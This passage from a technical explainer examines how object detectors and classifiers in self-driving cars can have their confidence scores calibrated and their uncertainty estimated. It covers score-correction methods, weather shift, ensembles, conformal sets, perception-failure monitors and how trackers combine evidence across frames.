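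More data doesn't seem to explain the improvement. After a standard correction to its scores, one network had an ECE of 0.0185 with preliminary training on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. This seems to conflict with Błasiok and colleagues' explanation that huge datasets improve calibration by narrowing the gap between training loss and loss on new data. But all these versions had their final training on the same 1.3 million images, so the test doesn't settle the matter. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture plays an important role, but call this speculation.

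Results from 2025 and 2026 vary too much to say whether modern networks' scores generally match how often they are right. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trained a convolutional network to tell vehicles from animals and found its scores far too close to 0 and 1. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), transformers can become overconfident too. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on the same clear daytime road scenes. Three versions of YOLO had ECEs of about 0.02 on similar scenes. Faster R-CNN, an older design that proposes regions and then classifies them, had 0.20, and the transformer-based DETR had 0.44.

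DETR's result is probably due more to its training than to its use of transformers. Mahin and colleagues gave all five detectors the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and DETR's average precision was only 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the mid-sized YOLOv8m. Still, accuracy doesn't reliably indicate calibration. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), two detectors had the same average precision on medium-sized objects, but one had clearly better-calibrated scores for them. Engineers therefore have to measure the calibration of the particular network that will go into the car.

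### Repairing the scores

The most common fixes convert the network's scores after it produces them, without changing the network. They need labelled images that the network wasn't trained on, and a separate labelled set to test the result.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The engineer runs the finished network on the labelled images, saves the logits, and finds the single number *T*, called the temperature, that gives the lowest cross-entropy when every logit is divided by it. From then on, the software divides all logits by *T* before applying softmax. With two classes and a logit gap of 4, the higher class gets a score of 0.98. A temperature of 2 reduces the gap to 2 and the score to 0.88. Temperatures below 1 raise the top score instead, which helps an underconfident network.

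Temperature scaling never changes the top class. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in order, and softmax keeps that order too, so the classifier makes exactly as many labelling mistakes as before. But temperature scaling can change whether the combined chance of several classes is above one half. In the earlier example of the dark shape, doubling the logits pushed the combined chance of a pedestrian or cyclist below one half, and a temperature of 2 would undo this.

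Correcting the scores can also change what a car does if nobody adjusts the threshold. A pedestrian whose score drops from 0.98 to 0.88 no longer passes a threshold of 0.9. In a detector with a separate sigmoid for each class, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 would give exactly the same boxes as before the correction. The corrected scores better match how often the detector is right, but the detector is no better at separating pedestrians from shadows.

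Platt scaling replaces a logit *z* with *az* + *b* and applies the sigmoid to the result, choosing *a* and *b* by minimizing cross-entropy on the labelled images. Temperature scaling for two classes is the special case in which *b* is zero and *a* is 1/*T*. Adding *b* can correct scores that are all too high or all too low, but it can also move a score across 0.5 and so change the answer. Franck and colleagues fitted a correction of the same form to their vehicle network, with *a* = 0.17 and *b* = −0.12. It turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.66.

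Isotonic regression sorts the labelled outputs by score and, without assuming a formula, fits a staircase that never goes down, choosing the steps that minimise squared error. For example, four equal groups with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 might be correct 20%, 50%, 40% and 75% of the time. Because the staircase can't drop from 50% to 40%, the method merges the middle two groups, and the new scores are 0.20, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.75. A staircase can fix scores that are too low in the middle of the range and too high at the top, which a single temperature can't. But it needs more data and no longer distinguishes between the merged groups.

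Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their image and document datasets. For detectors, isotonic regression has done well. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu and colleagues, 2024) criticised earlier comparisons for measuring accuracy and calibration on different sets of boxes, and for neglecting missed objects. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that in Kuzucu and colleagues' fairer test, isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR, a detector with calibration built into its training, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on everyday photographs.

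Adjusting a detector's confidence scores can also account for each box's position and size, so that near and distant pedestrians get different corrections. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* found in its experiments that fitted formulas did this better than looking up the observed accuracy in a table of bins. The table split each of five quantities into three bins, giving 243 cells, and many probably held too few detections to measure accuracy reliably.

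Engineers also have to correct the scores at the right point in the software. According to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Faster R-CNN's scores for objects were too low before its clean-up steps, such as the removal of duplicate boxes, and too high after them. A correction fitted to the raw output would raise the scores, even though the clean-up already leaves them too high.

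### Fog, rain and darkness

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit a repair come from the same source as the images it is later used on. A change in weather breaks this assumption. Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a separate dataset with 490 images of fog, 1,661 of rain, 496 of snow and 487 of night. The table gives the ECE in each condition and the drop in average precision from clear days to night.

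| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Precision lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |

The YOLO detectors have a lower ECE at night than on clear days, although they lose more than half of their average precision. YOLOv8m's results for people show how this can happen. At night, 78% of its detections of people were correct, compared with 74% on clear days, but it found only 32% of the people in the images, down from 54%. The people it missed had no score, so they couldn't raise the ECE.

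Mahin and colleagues conclude that YOLO's confidence stays reliable in bad weather. Their low ECE figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the paper doesn't give the minimum score a box needed to be included in the calculation. If nearly all boxes counted, thousands with scores close to zero, almost all of them correctly scored low, could keep the average error low even if the other scores were unreliable. The same caution applies to the very small error that Taylor and colleagues measured on BDD100K, since they included even boxes with scores close to zero.

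The drop in average precision also needs careful interpretation, because the measure gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For people alone, YOLOv8m's drop was 35%. The cameras, places and labels also changed between the two datasets, so weather and darkness may not account for the whole difference.

"Fog" covers very different conditions. In ACDC's fog, the YOLO detectors lost almost no average precision. In the foggy images that Taylor and colleagues used from another dataset, DAWN, the probabilities they fitted were too low, so a system using them would discard boxes it should keep. Bad weather doesn't always make a network overconfident, and lowering all scores in fog could make the underestimate worse.

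Correcting the scores can still help in unfamiliar conditions. Taylor and colleagues report results from Kuzucu and colleagues on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of clear street scenes with artificial fog added. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, on a measure that also takes box position into account. The fog still made the boxes less accurate.

The usual corrections use only the score. If detections scored 0.8 are right 75% of the time on clear days and 55% in fog, no single corrected value is accurate for both. A correction fitted to mixed data will be close to the clear-weather one, because most driving data comes from clear weather. Fitting a separate correction for each condition requires labelled images of each, and the car must be able to recognise which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues plan to test separate corrections, but their methods couldn't reliably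 identify fog from camera images alone.

Choosing a network that is already well calibrated may work better on unfamiliar images than correcting a poorly calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues found that the architectures with the best calibration on ordinary images also had the best calibration on altered and unusual ones. They contrast this with earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who compared methods for improving calibration and found that gains on familiar images didn't necessarily carry over to unfamiliar ones. Both results come from classifiers rather than from the detectors used in driving.

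### Missed objects and empty road

Converting the scores cannot add a box that the detector never produced. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, make this point by splitting detection into two steps, proposing candidate regions and then judging them. If a detector proposes regions for only 60 of 100 pedestrians in fog, it can find at most 60, even with perfect scores.

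Oksuz and colleagues, in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (2023), trained a version of Faster R-CNN on one driving dataset and tested it on another. According to Taylor and colleagues, 13.2% of its boxes were wrong at its chosen threshold, but it missed 58.1% of the objects. Lowering the scores of the wrong boxes would not help it find the missed objects.

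A planner needs the probability that the road ahead is empty, but a list of bounding boxes has no score for the space between them. Multiplying a segmentation network's road probabilities for every pixel in a patch gives far too low a result, because it treats neighbouring pixels as independent. For a patch of 1,000 pixels, each 99.9% likely to be road, the product is only 0.37.

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, trained a network to output the density of object centres across the image. Adding up the density over a patch gives the expected number of centres, *m*. If the centres follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the probability that the patch contains no centres is exp(−*m*). For example, if *m* is 0.02, the probability is 0.98.

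One study tested random patches in German street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. For patches of 1,000 pixels, its method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.003, compared with 0.22 for the same type of network used for segmentation. Even after temperature scaling and similar corrections, the segmentation networks had an ECE at least ten times as high.

Some of this success comes from an easy test. A patch of 1,000 pixels covers about 0.05% of a Cityscapes image, so almost every random patch contains no object centre, and a constant score near 1 would also have a tiny ECE. The method does better than a constant, since its reliability diagram stays fairly close to the diagonal, with larger gaps in the middle. But a patch without a centre can still contain part of a bus. When Riedlinger and colleagues tested whether any object's box overlapped the patch, the ECE rose to between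 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the network. Their detectors had an average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN.

### Checking calibration after the car is on the road

A test before a car goes on sale can't cover every later change in its cameras, its software or the roads it uses. Franck and colleagues adapted a control chart, a tool that factories use to spot a drifting process, to detect when a network loses calibration. The chart keeps a running total, *S*, and updates it after each output:

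new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *W*)

*W* = ln(P(outcome, if the scores are miscalibrated) / P(outcome, if they are calibrated))

The user first chooses what kind of miscalibration to look for, such as overconfidence that doubles the logits. With that overconfidence, outputs scored 0.98 would be correct only 87.5% of the time. Each correct output with that score lowers the running total *S* by 0.11, and each wrong one raises it by 1.83. If 2% of these outputs are wrong, as the score implies, *S* keeps drifting back to zero, but if 12.5% are wrong, it climbs until it passes a limit and triggers an alarm.

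Franck and colleagues tried the chart on their network for telling vehicles from animals. They left birds and aeroplanes out of its training and then corrected its scores. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 test images, which also contained no birds or aeroplanes. From then on, half of the images showed one or the other, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. New kinds of object would rarely appear this often on real roads, so an alarm would probably take longer. The result also depended on the kind of miscalibration the chart was set to look for. Charts set to look for underconfidence, or for fewer vehicles than predicted, did not detect the change.

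For a car, the harder problem is finding out which outputs were correct. The chart needs the true outcome for each one, but when a car brakes for a reflection, its data may never show that nobody was there. A closer view a second later, a lidar measurement or a person reviewing the recording could settle some cases. If the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no score to enter in the chart. A manufacturer that pools data from all weather could also overlook a loss of calibration in fog, because rare conditions have little effect on the overall result, just as a rare class has little effect on the ECE.

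After an alarm, Franck and colleagues recommend finding the cause before refitting the repair on recent data. The cause could be a software update without recalibration, a change of season or a new kind of object.

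## Scenes unlike the training data

A network can give one class a high score even when a camera image resembles nothing in the training data. Training only adjusts the scores on training images, and cross-entropy doesn't reward even scores on any others. The dark shape on the road at night therefore won't necessarily get about a third each for pedestrian, cyclist and debris. For one very common type of network, there is a proof that the top score approaches 1 as the input moves farther from the training data.

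### Why scores can rise far from the training data

The proof in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) covers networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. If we multiply all the numbers in an input by an ever larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening, and softmax turns a wide gap into a score near 1.

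Suppose that in this last region the pedestrian logit grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance and the debris logit by 0.2. At a distance of 10 the gap is 3 and the pedestrian score is 0.95. At a distance of 20 the gap is 6 and the score is 0.998. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because a temperature of 2 halves the gap but doubling the distance restores it.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so real camera images can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to them. A deer in the headlights is also unfamiliar in a different way from a familiar image with every pixel value multiplied by a thousand. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks lowers the scores for unfamiliar inputs, but only experiments can show what happens with real images.

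In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Its performance dropped by more than 90%, but its confidence by only 14%. Confidence fell fairly steadily as errors increased, with a rank correlation of about 0.84, so the scores were still of some use for detecting errors, but they were badly wrong as probabilities.

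Training can also lower the scores directly. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised high scores on them. This reduced the scores on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets. They used small benchmark images, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a deer on a road.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A pedestrian 150 metres away in fog may cover only a dozen grey pixels, and a signpost might look the same. More training images wouldn't help the network tell them apart, because the information isn't in the picture. This is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. A deer lying on the road in clear daylight is easy for a person to recognise, but a network that saw no deer in training has no basis for scoring it. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more images of deer would reduce it.

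Either kind of uncertainty can produce a pedestrian score of 0.5, but they need different remedies. As the car approaches the shape in the fog, the image improves and the score probably will too. A closer view of the deer may not help, and the manufacturer has to collect more data and retrain the network. The standard deviation that a network can output for a pedestrian's distance covers only data uncertainty, because the network learns it from the same training images as the distance itself.

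Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, estimated data uncertainty and model uncertainty for a segmentation network trained on road scenes. Data uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and far from the camera. Where the network failed to mark a footpath in one image, model uncertainty was high but data uncertainty wasn't. Training on only a quarter of the road images raised the average model uncertainty by 44%.

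Kendall and Gal also gave the road network pictures of indoor rooms. Its model uncertainty rose almost ninefold, which supports using it to detect unfamiliar scenes. They conclude that data uncertainty doesn't increase for unfamiliar inputs, but it more than doubled in this test, so the two estimates are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. The test was also easy, because a living room is much less like a street than anything a car is likely to encounter.

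### Running one network many times

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which reduces overfitting. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they keep it on and run the same image through the network several times with different units switched off. The average of the softmax scores becomes the new score, and the spread between runs is the estimate of model uncertainty. Model uncertainty is low if a pedestrian scores between 0.80 and 0.84 in every run, and high if the scores range from 0.2 to 0.9.

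The drawback is computing time. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs per image, which often makes processing 50 times slower for networks like theirs. A single run of their network took 150 milliseconds, so 50 runs would take 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers more than 100 metres. Newer chips are faster, but the work still grows with the number of runs. If only the last few layers use dropout, the software can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest.

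Vogt and colleagues at the car-parts supplier ZF run each camera frame through the network only once, with different units switched off each time. The software then compares the results over a short window of successive frames. This needs no extra runs, but changes in the scene between frames also look like model uncertainty. The faster the car and the lower the frame rate, the shorter the window has to be.

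For each pixel, their method counts how often each class came first. If all five runs label a pixel "road", its uncertainty is 0. If three label it "road" and two "pavement", their formula gives 0.45. The software then averages the uncertainty over the frame and compares the result with thresholds for warning the driver, slowing down or moving to a safe state. The average is suited to detecting changes that affect the whole image, such as nightfall or snow, but a deer that covers 1% of the image, with an uncertainty of 0.45 at each of its pixels, would raise it by only 0.0045.

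### Comparing several networks

A deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks instead of one network with randomly switched-off units. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the images in a different order. Training brings the networks to similar scores on familiar images but doesn't force their scores to match on unfamiliar ones, so differences between the scores are a sign of model uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell recommend using five networks and report that ensembles matched Monte Carlo dropout or did significantly better.

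The ensemble's score is the average of the networks' scores, but the average alone hides the differences. Suppose two networks give a shape pedestrian scores of 0.95 and 0.15, and give another shape 0.55 each. Both averages are 0.55. To tell the cases apart, engineers can use entropy, a measure of how undecided a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question with a score of *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

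Entropy is zero for a score of 0 or 1 and highest for a score of 0.5, at 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy of the networks' average score measures the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of their individual scores estimates the data uncertainty. The difference between them estimates the model uncertainty.

| | Scores of 0.95 and 0.15 | Scores of 0.55 and 0.55 |
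|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average of the entropies | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Difference (model uncertainty) | 0.38 | 0 |

The same approach works for distances. If one network puts a pedestrian at 30 metres and another at 40, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the combined estimate is 35 metres. Its variance is 29, of which 4 comes from the networks' own uncertainty and 25 from the gap between their estimates, so the combined standard deviation is about 5.4 metres.

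Five networks need five times the training and five times the computing in the car, though they can run side by side. More seriously, all five learn from the same images, so they can make the same mistake. If every network scores the deer as debris at 0.97, the difference in entropy is zero. Ensembles can also give false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports that an ensemble flagged the boundaries between familiar objects in lidar scenes, where data uncertainty is high, instead of reliably picking out the unknown objects.

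### Evidence and sets of probabilities

Evidential networks estimate model uncertainty in a single run, which makes them attractive for cars. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence for each class. In the version that *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes, the evidence for class *i* is *e*ᵢ = ln(1 + exp(*z*ᵢ)), where *z*ᵢ is the logit, so it is never negative. With *K* classes,

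*S* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ + *K*

probability of class *i* = (*e*ᵢ + 1) / *S*

uncertainty = *K* / *S*

The amounts of evidence the network finds for each class define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible list of class probabilities. If the network finds no evidence for pedestrian, cyclist or debris, each gets a probability of one third, and the uncertainty is 1. If it finds 20 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still one third, but the uncertainty is 0.05. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses this difference to separate missing evidence, which indicates model uncertainty, from conflicting evidence, which indicates data uncertainty.

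The weakness comes from the training, because a label gives the correct class but not how much evidence the network should have found. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the proposed losses don't reward a network for representing its model uncertainty faithfully. A common loss averages the cross-entropy over the distribution, which penalises any spread. If the correct class has a probability of exactly 0.5, the loss is 0.69, but if the distribution is split evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the loss rises to 0.78 even though the average probability is the same. The loss is therefore lowest for a distribution with no spread, which would mean no model uncertainty. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) credits the formal proof to Jürgens, Meinert and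 colleagues, in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024).

Engineers add a penalty that pulls the distribution towards "no evidence". The uncertainty depends partly on how heavily they weight this penalty. Jürgens and colleagues describe the resulting values as relative, not absolute. An image with an uncertainty of 0.4 may be correctly ranked as more uncertain than one at 0.2, but 0.4 doesn't correspond to a fixed chance of error.

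A relative measure can still be useful for finding obstacles. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared an evidential method with a standard one on several sets of road images containing unexpected objects. The evidential method did better on all of them, with the biggest gain on real obstacles such as boxes and pallets. But both methods were trained on examples of foreign objects, so the results don't show how an evidential network would do without them.

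*Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) describes a network that assigns weight to groups of classes as well as to single classes, instead of giving each class one probability. For the dark shape, it might assign 0.3 to "pedestrian", 0.1 to "cyclist", 0.4 to "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.2 to "any of the three". The probability of a pedestrian then lies between 0.3, the weight on that class alone, and 0.9, the total weight on every group that includes it. A wider range means more model uncertainty. A planner could use the upper end when deciding whether to slow down, but the range is reliable only if the network has learned to assign these weights well.

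### Label sets with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction also produces sets, but it works with the scores of any trained network. Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled night-time shapes that the network didn't train on, and wants sets that contain the correct class at least 90% of the time. For each shape, the engineer records the network's score for the correct class, then takes the tenth lowest of these 99 scores as the cut-off. The set for a new shape includes every class that scores at or above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.30, the dark shape with scores of 0.35 for pedestrian, 0.19 for cyclist and 0.47 for debris gets the set "pedestrian or debris".

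This works because, if the new shape comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its correct class is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. The chance that it is among the ten lowest, and so below the cut-off, is 10%. This holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or the network is poor, but a poor network needs a lower cut-off, so its sets contain more classes and are less useful.

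The guarantee fails when new scenes differ from the held-out ones. If fog lowers the scores of correct classes, more than 10% of them will fall below the cut-off, and the software cannot detect this without labels. A deer can never be in the set, because the network has no such class. The 90% is also an average over all scenes. If 5% of the held-out scenes are foggy, the sets could contain the correct class 92% of the time in clear weather and only 52% of the time in fog. A separate cut-off for fog could fix this, but it has the same practical difficulties as correcting the scores separately for fog.

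### Monitors that predict failure

A car can also run a separate program that checks whether perception is failing. In their review of such monitors, Yatbaz and colleagues list several things to check besides confidence. The program can examine the raw sensor data for signs of poor input, such as darkness or bad weather. Mud on a camera lens, for instance, produces a patch that stays the same while the rest of the image moves. This kind of check would miss an unfamiliar object in a sharp image. Other monitors use stored records of how perception performed under similar conditions.

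Monitors can also look for inconsistencies, such as an object that appears in the tracker's output but not in the detector's, or in the lidar data but not in the camera's. This works only if at least some of the results are right. If the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian, their results match and the monitor raises no alarm.

Much recent work tries to predict a detector's errors from its internal activations, the numbers its units compute before the final output. Researchers run a trained detector on labelled images and mark each frame in which it misses an object. They then train a small second network to recognise those frames from the activations. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the second network gives a higher alarm value to a randomly chosen frame with an error than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

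Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested a monitor of this kind on two road-image datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, and compared it with a monitor trained on confidence scores.

| Detector and dataset | AUROC from scores | AUROC from activations | Error frames missed, scores | Error frames missed, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.91 | 18% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.84 | 31% | 20% |
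| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.80 | 42% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.72 | 17% | 3% |

On BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, activations barely improved the AUROC. Missed error frames therefore probably fell from 17% to 3% mostly because the monitor raised more alarms, not because it separated the frames better.

*TRIM* (2026), by Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, tests a monitor on lidar data from the nuScenes driving dataset. The monitor uses activations from four frames covering 1.5 seconds to look for missed road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame, but false alarms were a serious problem. When the researchers set it to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. The test set had 918 frames with a miss out of 6,019,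 so about 870 alarms would be correct and 3,900 false. That means only 18% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. Even when it was set to catch only half of the frames with a miss, it raised false alarms on 24% of the others.

Confidence scores did even worse in the same test, with an AUROC of 0.436. The researchers think this is probably because frames with a miss usually contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest score in the frame. But the highest score is a weak basis for comparison, since it belongs to the object the detector found most easily.

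A monitor that makes fuller use of a system's outputs may not need the activations. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, using a network that maps lanes and a planner that turns camera images into a path. In detecting lane errors that averaged more than half a metre, a monitor using activations had an AUROC of 0.780, while one using only the mapped lanes, including their confidence, length and curvature, had 0.825. For the planner, a monitor using activations had 0.868, while one using the car's motion, route command and planned path had 0.924. Adding activations to the outputs brought no clear improvement in either case.

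These results don't contradict Keser and Knoll's, because their comparison used confidence scores alone. Advani and colleagues also didn't test for missed objects, and their lane test left out frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one. Activations may still help most when the output omits an object or lane.

### Unknown objects without a detection

Dropout, ensembles and evidential outputs can only estimate the uncertainty of a result that the network has produced. A segmentation network labels every pixel or lidar point, so even an unknown object gets scores that these methods can use. In the lidar study that found false alarms along object boundaries, the study's own method, based on statistical models called Gaussian mixtures, had an AUROC of 0.91 for unknown objects such as placards and rubbish bins. But at a setting that caught 95% of the unknown points, it also flagged 40%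 of the familiar ones. Cyclists were among the familiar objects that tended to get high model uncertainty.

A detector has a harder problem, because it is trained to ignore everything outside its list of classes. It may treat a deer as background and draw no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined a common test in which a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K receives images of unknown objects. The detector produced no box above its threshold in 59% of the images in one set. The usual AUROC figures for this test cover only the boxes the detector produces, so a method can score well even when the detector misses most of the unknown objects.

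Montoya and colleagues removed images that contained familiar classes and counted how many of the labelled unknown objects each method found. For detectors trained on BDD100K, methods based on the final outputs found about 3% of these objects, and methods based on internal features found about 9%. Detectors trained on everyday photographs did better with unknown objects that resembled their training classes, finding about 14%. Detectors were more likely to ignore objects that differed more from the training classes.

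These percentages probably don't apply directly to roads, because the test images were everyday photographs and the driving detectors had learned only from street scenes. A lower threshold would also give the methods more boxes to examine, including more false ones. A monitor like TRIM can warn that the detector has missed something ahead, even without a box, but it can't locate the object. Lidar can provide the position, since a deer reflects laser pulses whether or not the detector has a class for it. Software that looks for lidar returns without a matching box could then treat the deer as an obstacle, though it would have to rule out returns from spray, steam and exhaust.

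## Combining scores over successive frames

Comparing successive frames helps to separate real obstacles from false ones, because spray and steam usually change shape or disappear within a second or so, while a deer lying in the road stays where it is. A detection in a single frame is rarely enough evidence of a real obstacle, since most things that might be obstacles are harmless.

### Updating the odds after each frame

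Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much each detection should count. For a possible obstacle,

P(real, given a detection) = P(detection, given real) × P(real) / P(detection)

The same formula holds with "not real" in place of "real". Dividing the first version by the second removes P(detection) and leaves a simpler rule about odds, meaning the probability that the obstacle is real divided by the probability that it isn't:

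new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(detection, given real) / P(detection, given not real)

Suppose 1% of possible obstacles are real, so the odds start at 1 to 99. The detector reports an obstacle in 80% of frames when it is real and in 20% when it is something harmless, so each detection is four times as likely if the obstacle is real.

| Detections in a row | Odds | Probability that the obstacle is real |
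|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 10.34 | 0.91 |

A frame without a detection lowers the odds. Here its likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so it cancels one detection. Such a frame is weak evidence when the detector often misses real objects. If the detector reported real obstacles in only 40% of frames and harmless things in 10%, a detection would still multiply the odds by four, but a frame without one would multiply them by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

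A tracker can also use the score itself, so that a detection at 0.9 counts for more than one at 0.6. But a calibrated score already reflects the base rate of real objects in the calibration data. To get a likelihood ratio, the tracker has to divide the odds from the score by the odds from that base rate. A score of 0.8 (odds of 4) gives a ratio of 4 if half the boxes in the data were real, but 16 if only a fifth were (odds of 0.25). A tracker that multiplies the odds from the raw scores without this division counts the base rate again in every frame.

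Overconfidence also accumulates over successive frames. If the probability of an obstacle starts at 0.01 and each detection is twice as likely when the obstacle is real as when it is not, five independent detections raise the probability to 0.24. A tracker that assumes each detection is four times as likely will calculate 0.91.

### When every frame repeats the same mistake

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the detector's errors in one frame are independent of its errors in the next, which is often far from true. At 30 frames per second, five frames span about 0.13 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h moves less than two metres in that time. The images are nearly identical, so a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in the first will probably look like one in the fifth. If the five frames carry only as much information as two independent ones, the odds are 16 to 99 and the probability is about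 0.14 rather than 0.91.

A small number of persistent errors can have this effect. Suppose the detector still reports harmless things in 20% of frames on average, but 2% of harmless things, such as life-size posters of people, trigger a detection in every frame, and all other errors are independent. The detector then reports a real obstacle five times in a row in 33% of cases and a harmless thing in 2%. The ratio is about 16, the same as for two independent frames.

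Repeated misses are just as misleading. If a tracker assigns a 90% probability to a pedestrian being present and the detector then misses the pedestrian in five successive frames, a calculation that treats the frames as independent cuts the probability to below 1%. But a dark coat against a dark background may have caused all five misses.

One remedy is to make each frame count for less. Raising each frame's ratio of 4 to the power 0.4 gives 1.74, and multiplying the ratios from five such frames gives the required 16. Engineers would have to find the right power from recorded drives by checking how often obstacles with a given combined probability turned out to be real. Calibrating each frame's scores isn't enough, because the error comes from how the tracker combines them.

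### What a track stores

Some trackers store the probability that an object exists as part of its track. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) proposes updating this probability from the detector's confidence scores, which can first be corrected for the object's position in the image. *Seg2Track++* (2026) also factors in how well the object's outline matches the track and whether the object is hidden. The probability decays while the track has no matching detection, and the tracker drops the object when the probability falls below a threshold.

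When an object is hidden, such as a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van, the detector reports nothing whether or not the object is still there. The likelihood ratio for a miss is therefore close to 1, and the probability that the pedestrian is there should hardly change. It should fall only as the pedestrian has time to walk away unseen, or when they fail to reappear where the tracker predicted.

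Many trackers count frames instead of combining scores. The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) creates a track only after a new detection has been matched in a set number of consecutive frames, and deletes it after a set number of frames without a match. According to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024), counting is the most common way to decide when a track should end. Counting gives a detection with a confidence score of 0.51 the same weight as one with a score of 0.99.

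A rule can require a minimum time as well as a minimum number of detections, which gives some protection against near-identical frames. In *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026), a new track stays tentative until it is half a second old and has at least five matches. The tracker deletes a tentative track after 0.2 seconds without a match and a confirmed one after 0.5 seconds. It outputs only confirmed tracks, so a planner relying on it would receive no information about a new object for the first half second, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 17 metres.

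When later software uses a confidence score for a whole track, that score is most often the average of the track's detection scores, according to *Minkowski Tracker* (2022). Averaging avoids overcounting repeated errors, but it doesn't accumulate evidence, so two detections at 0.6 give the same score as fifty. It also doesn't account for the chance that the tracker has joined detections of different objects. *Minkowski Tracker* therefore combines each detection score with the probability that the detection belongs to the track.

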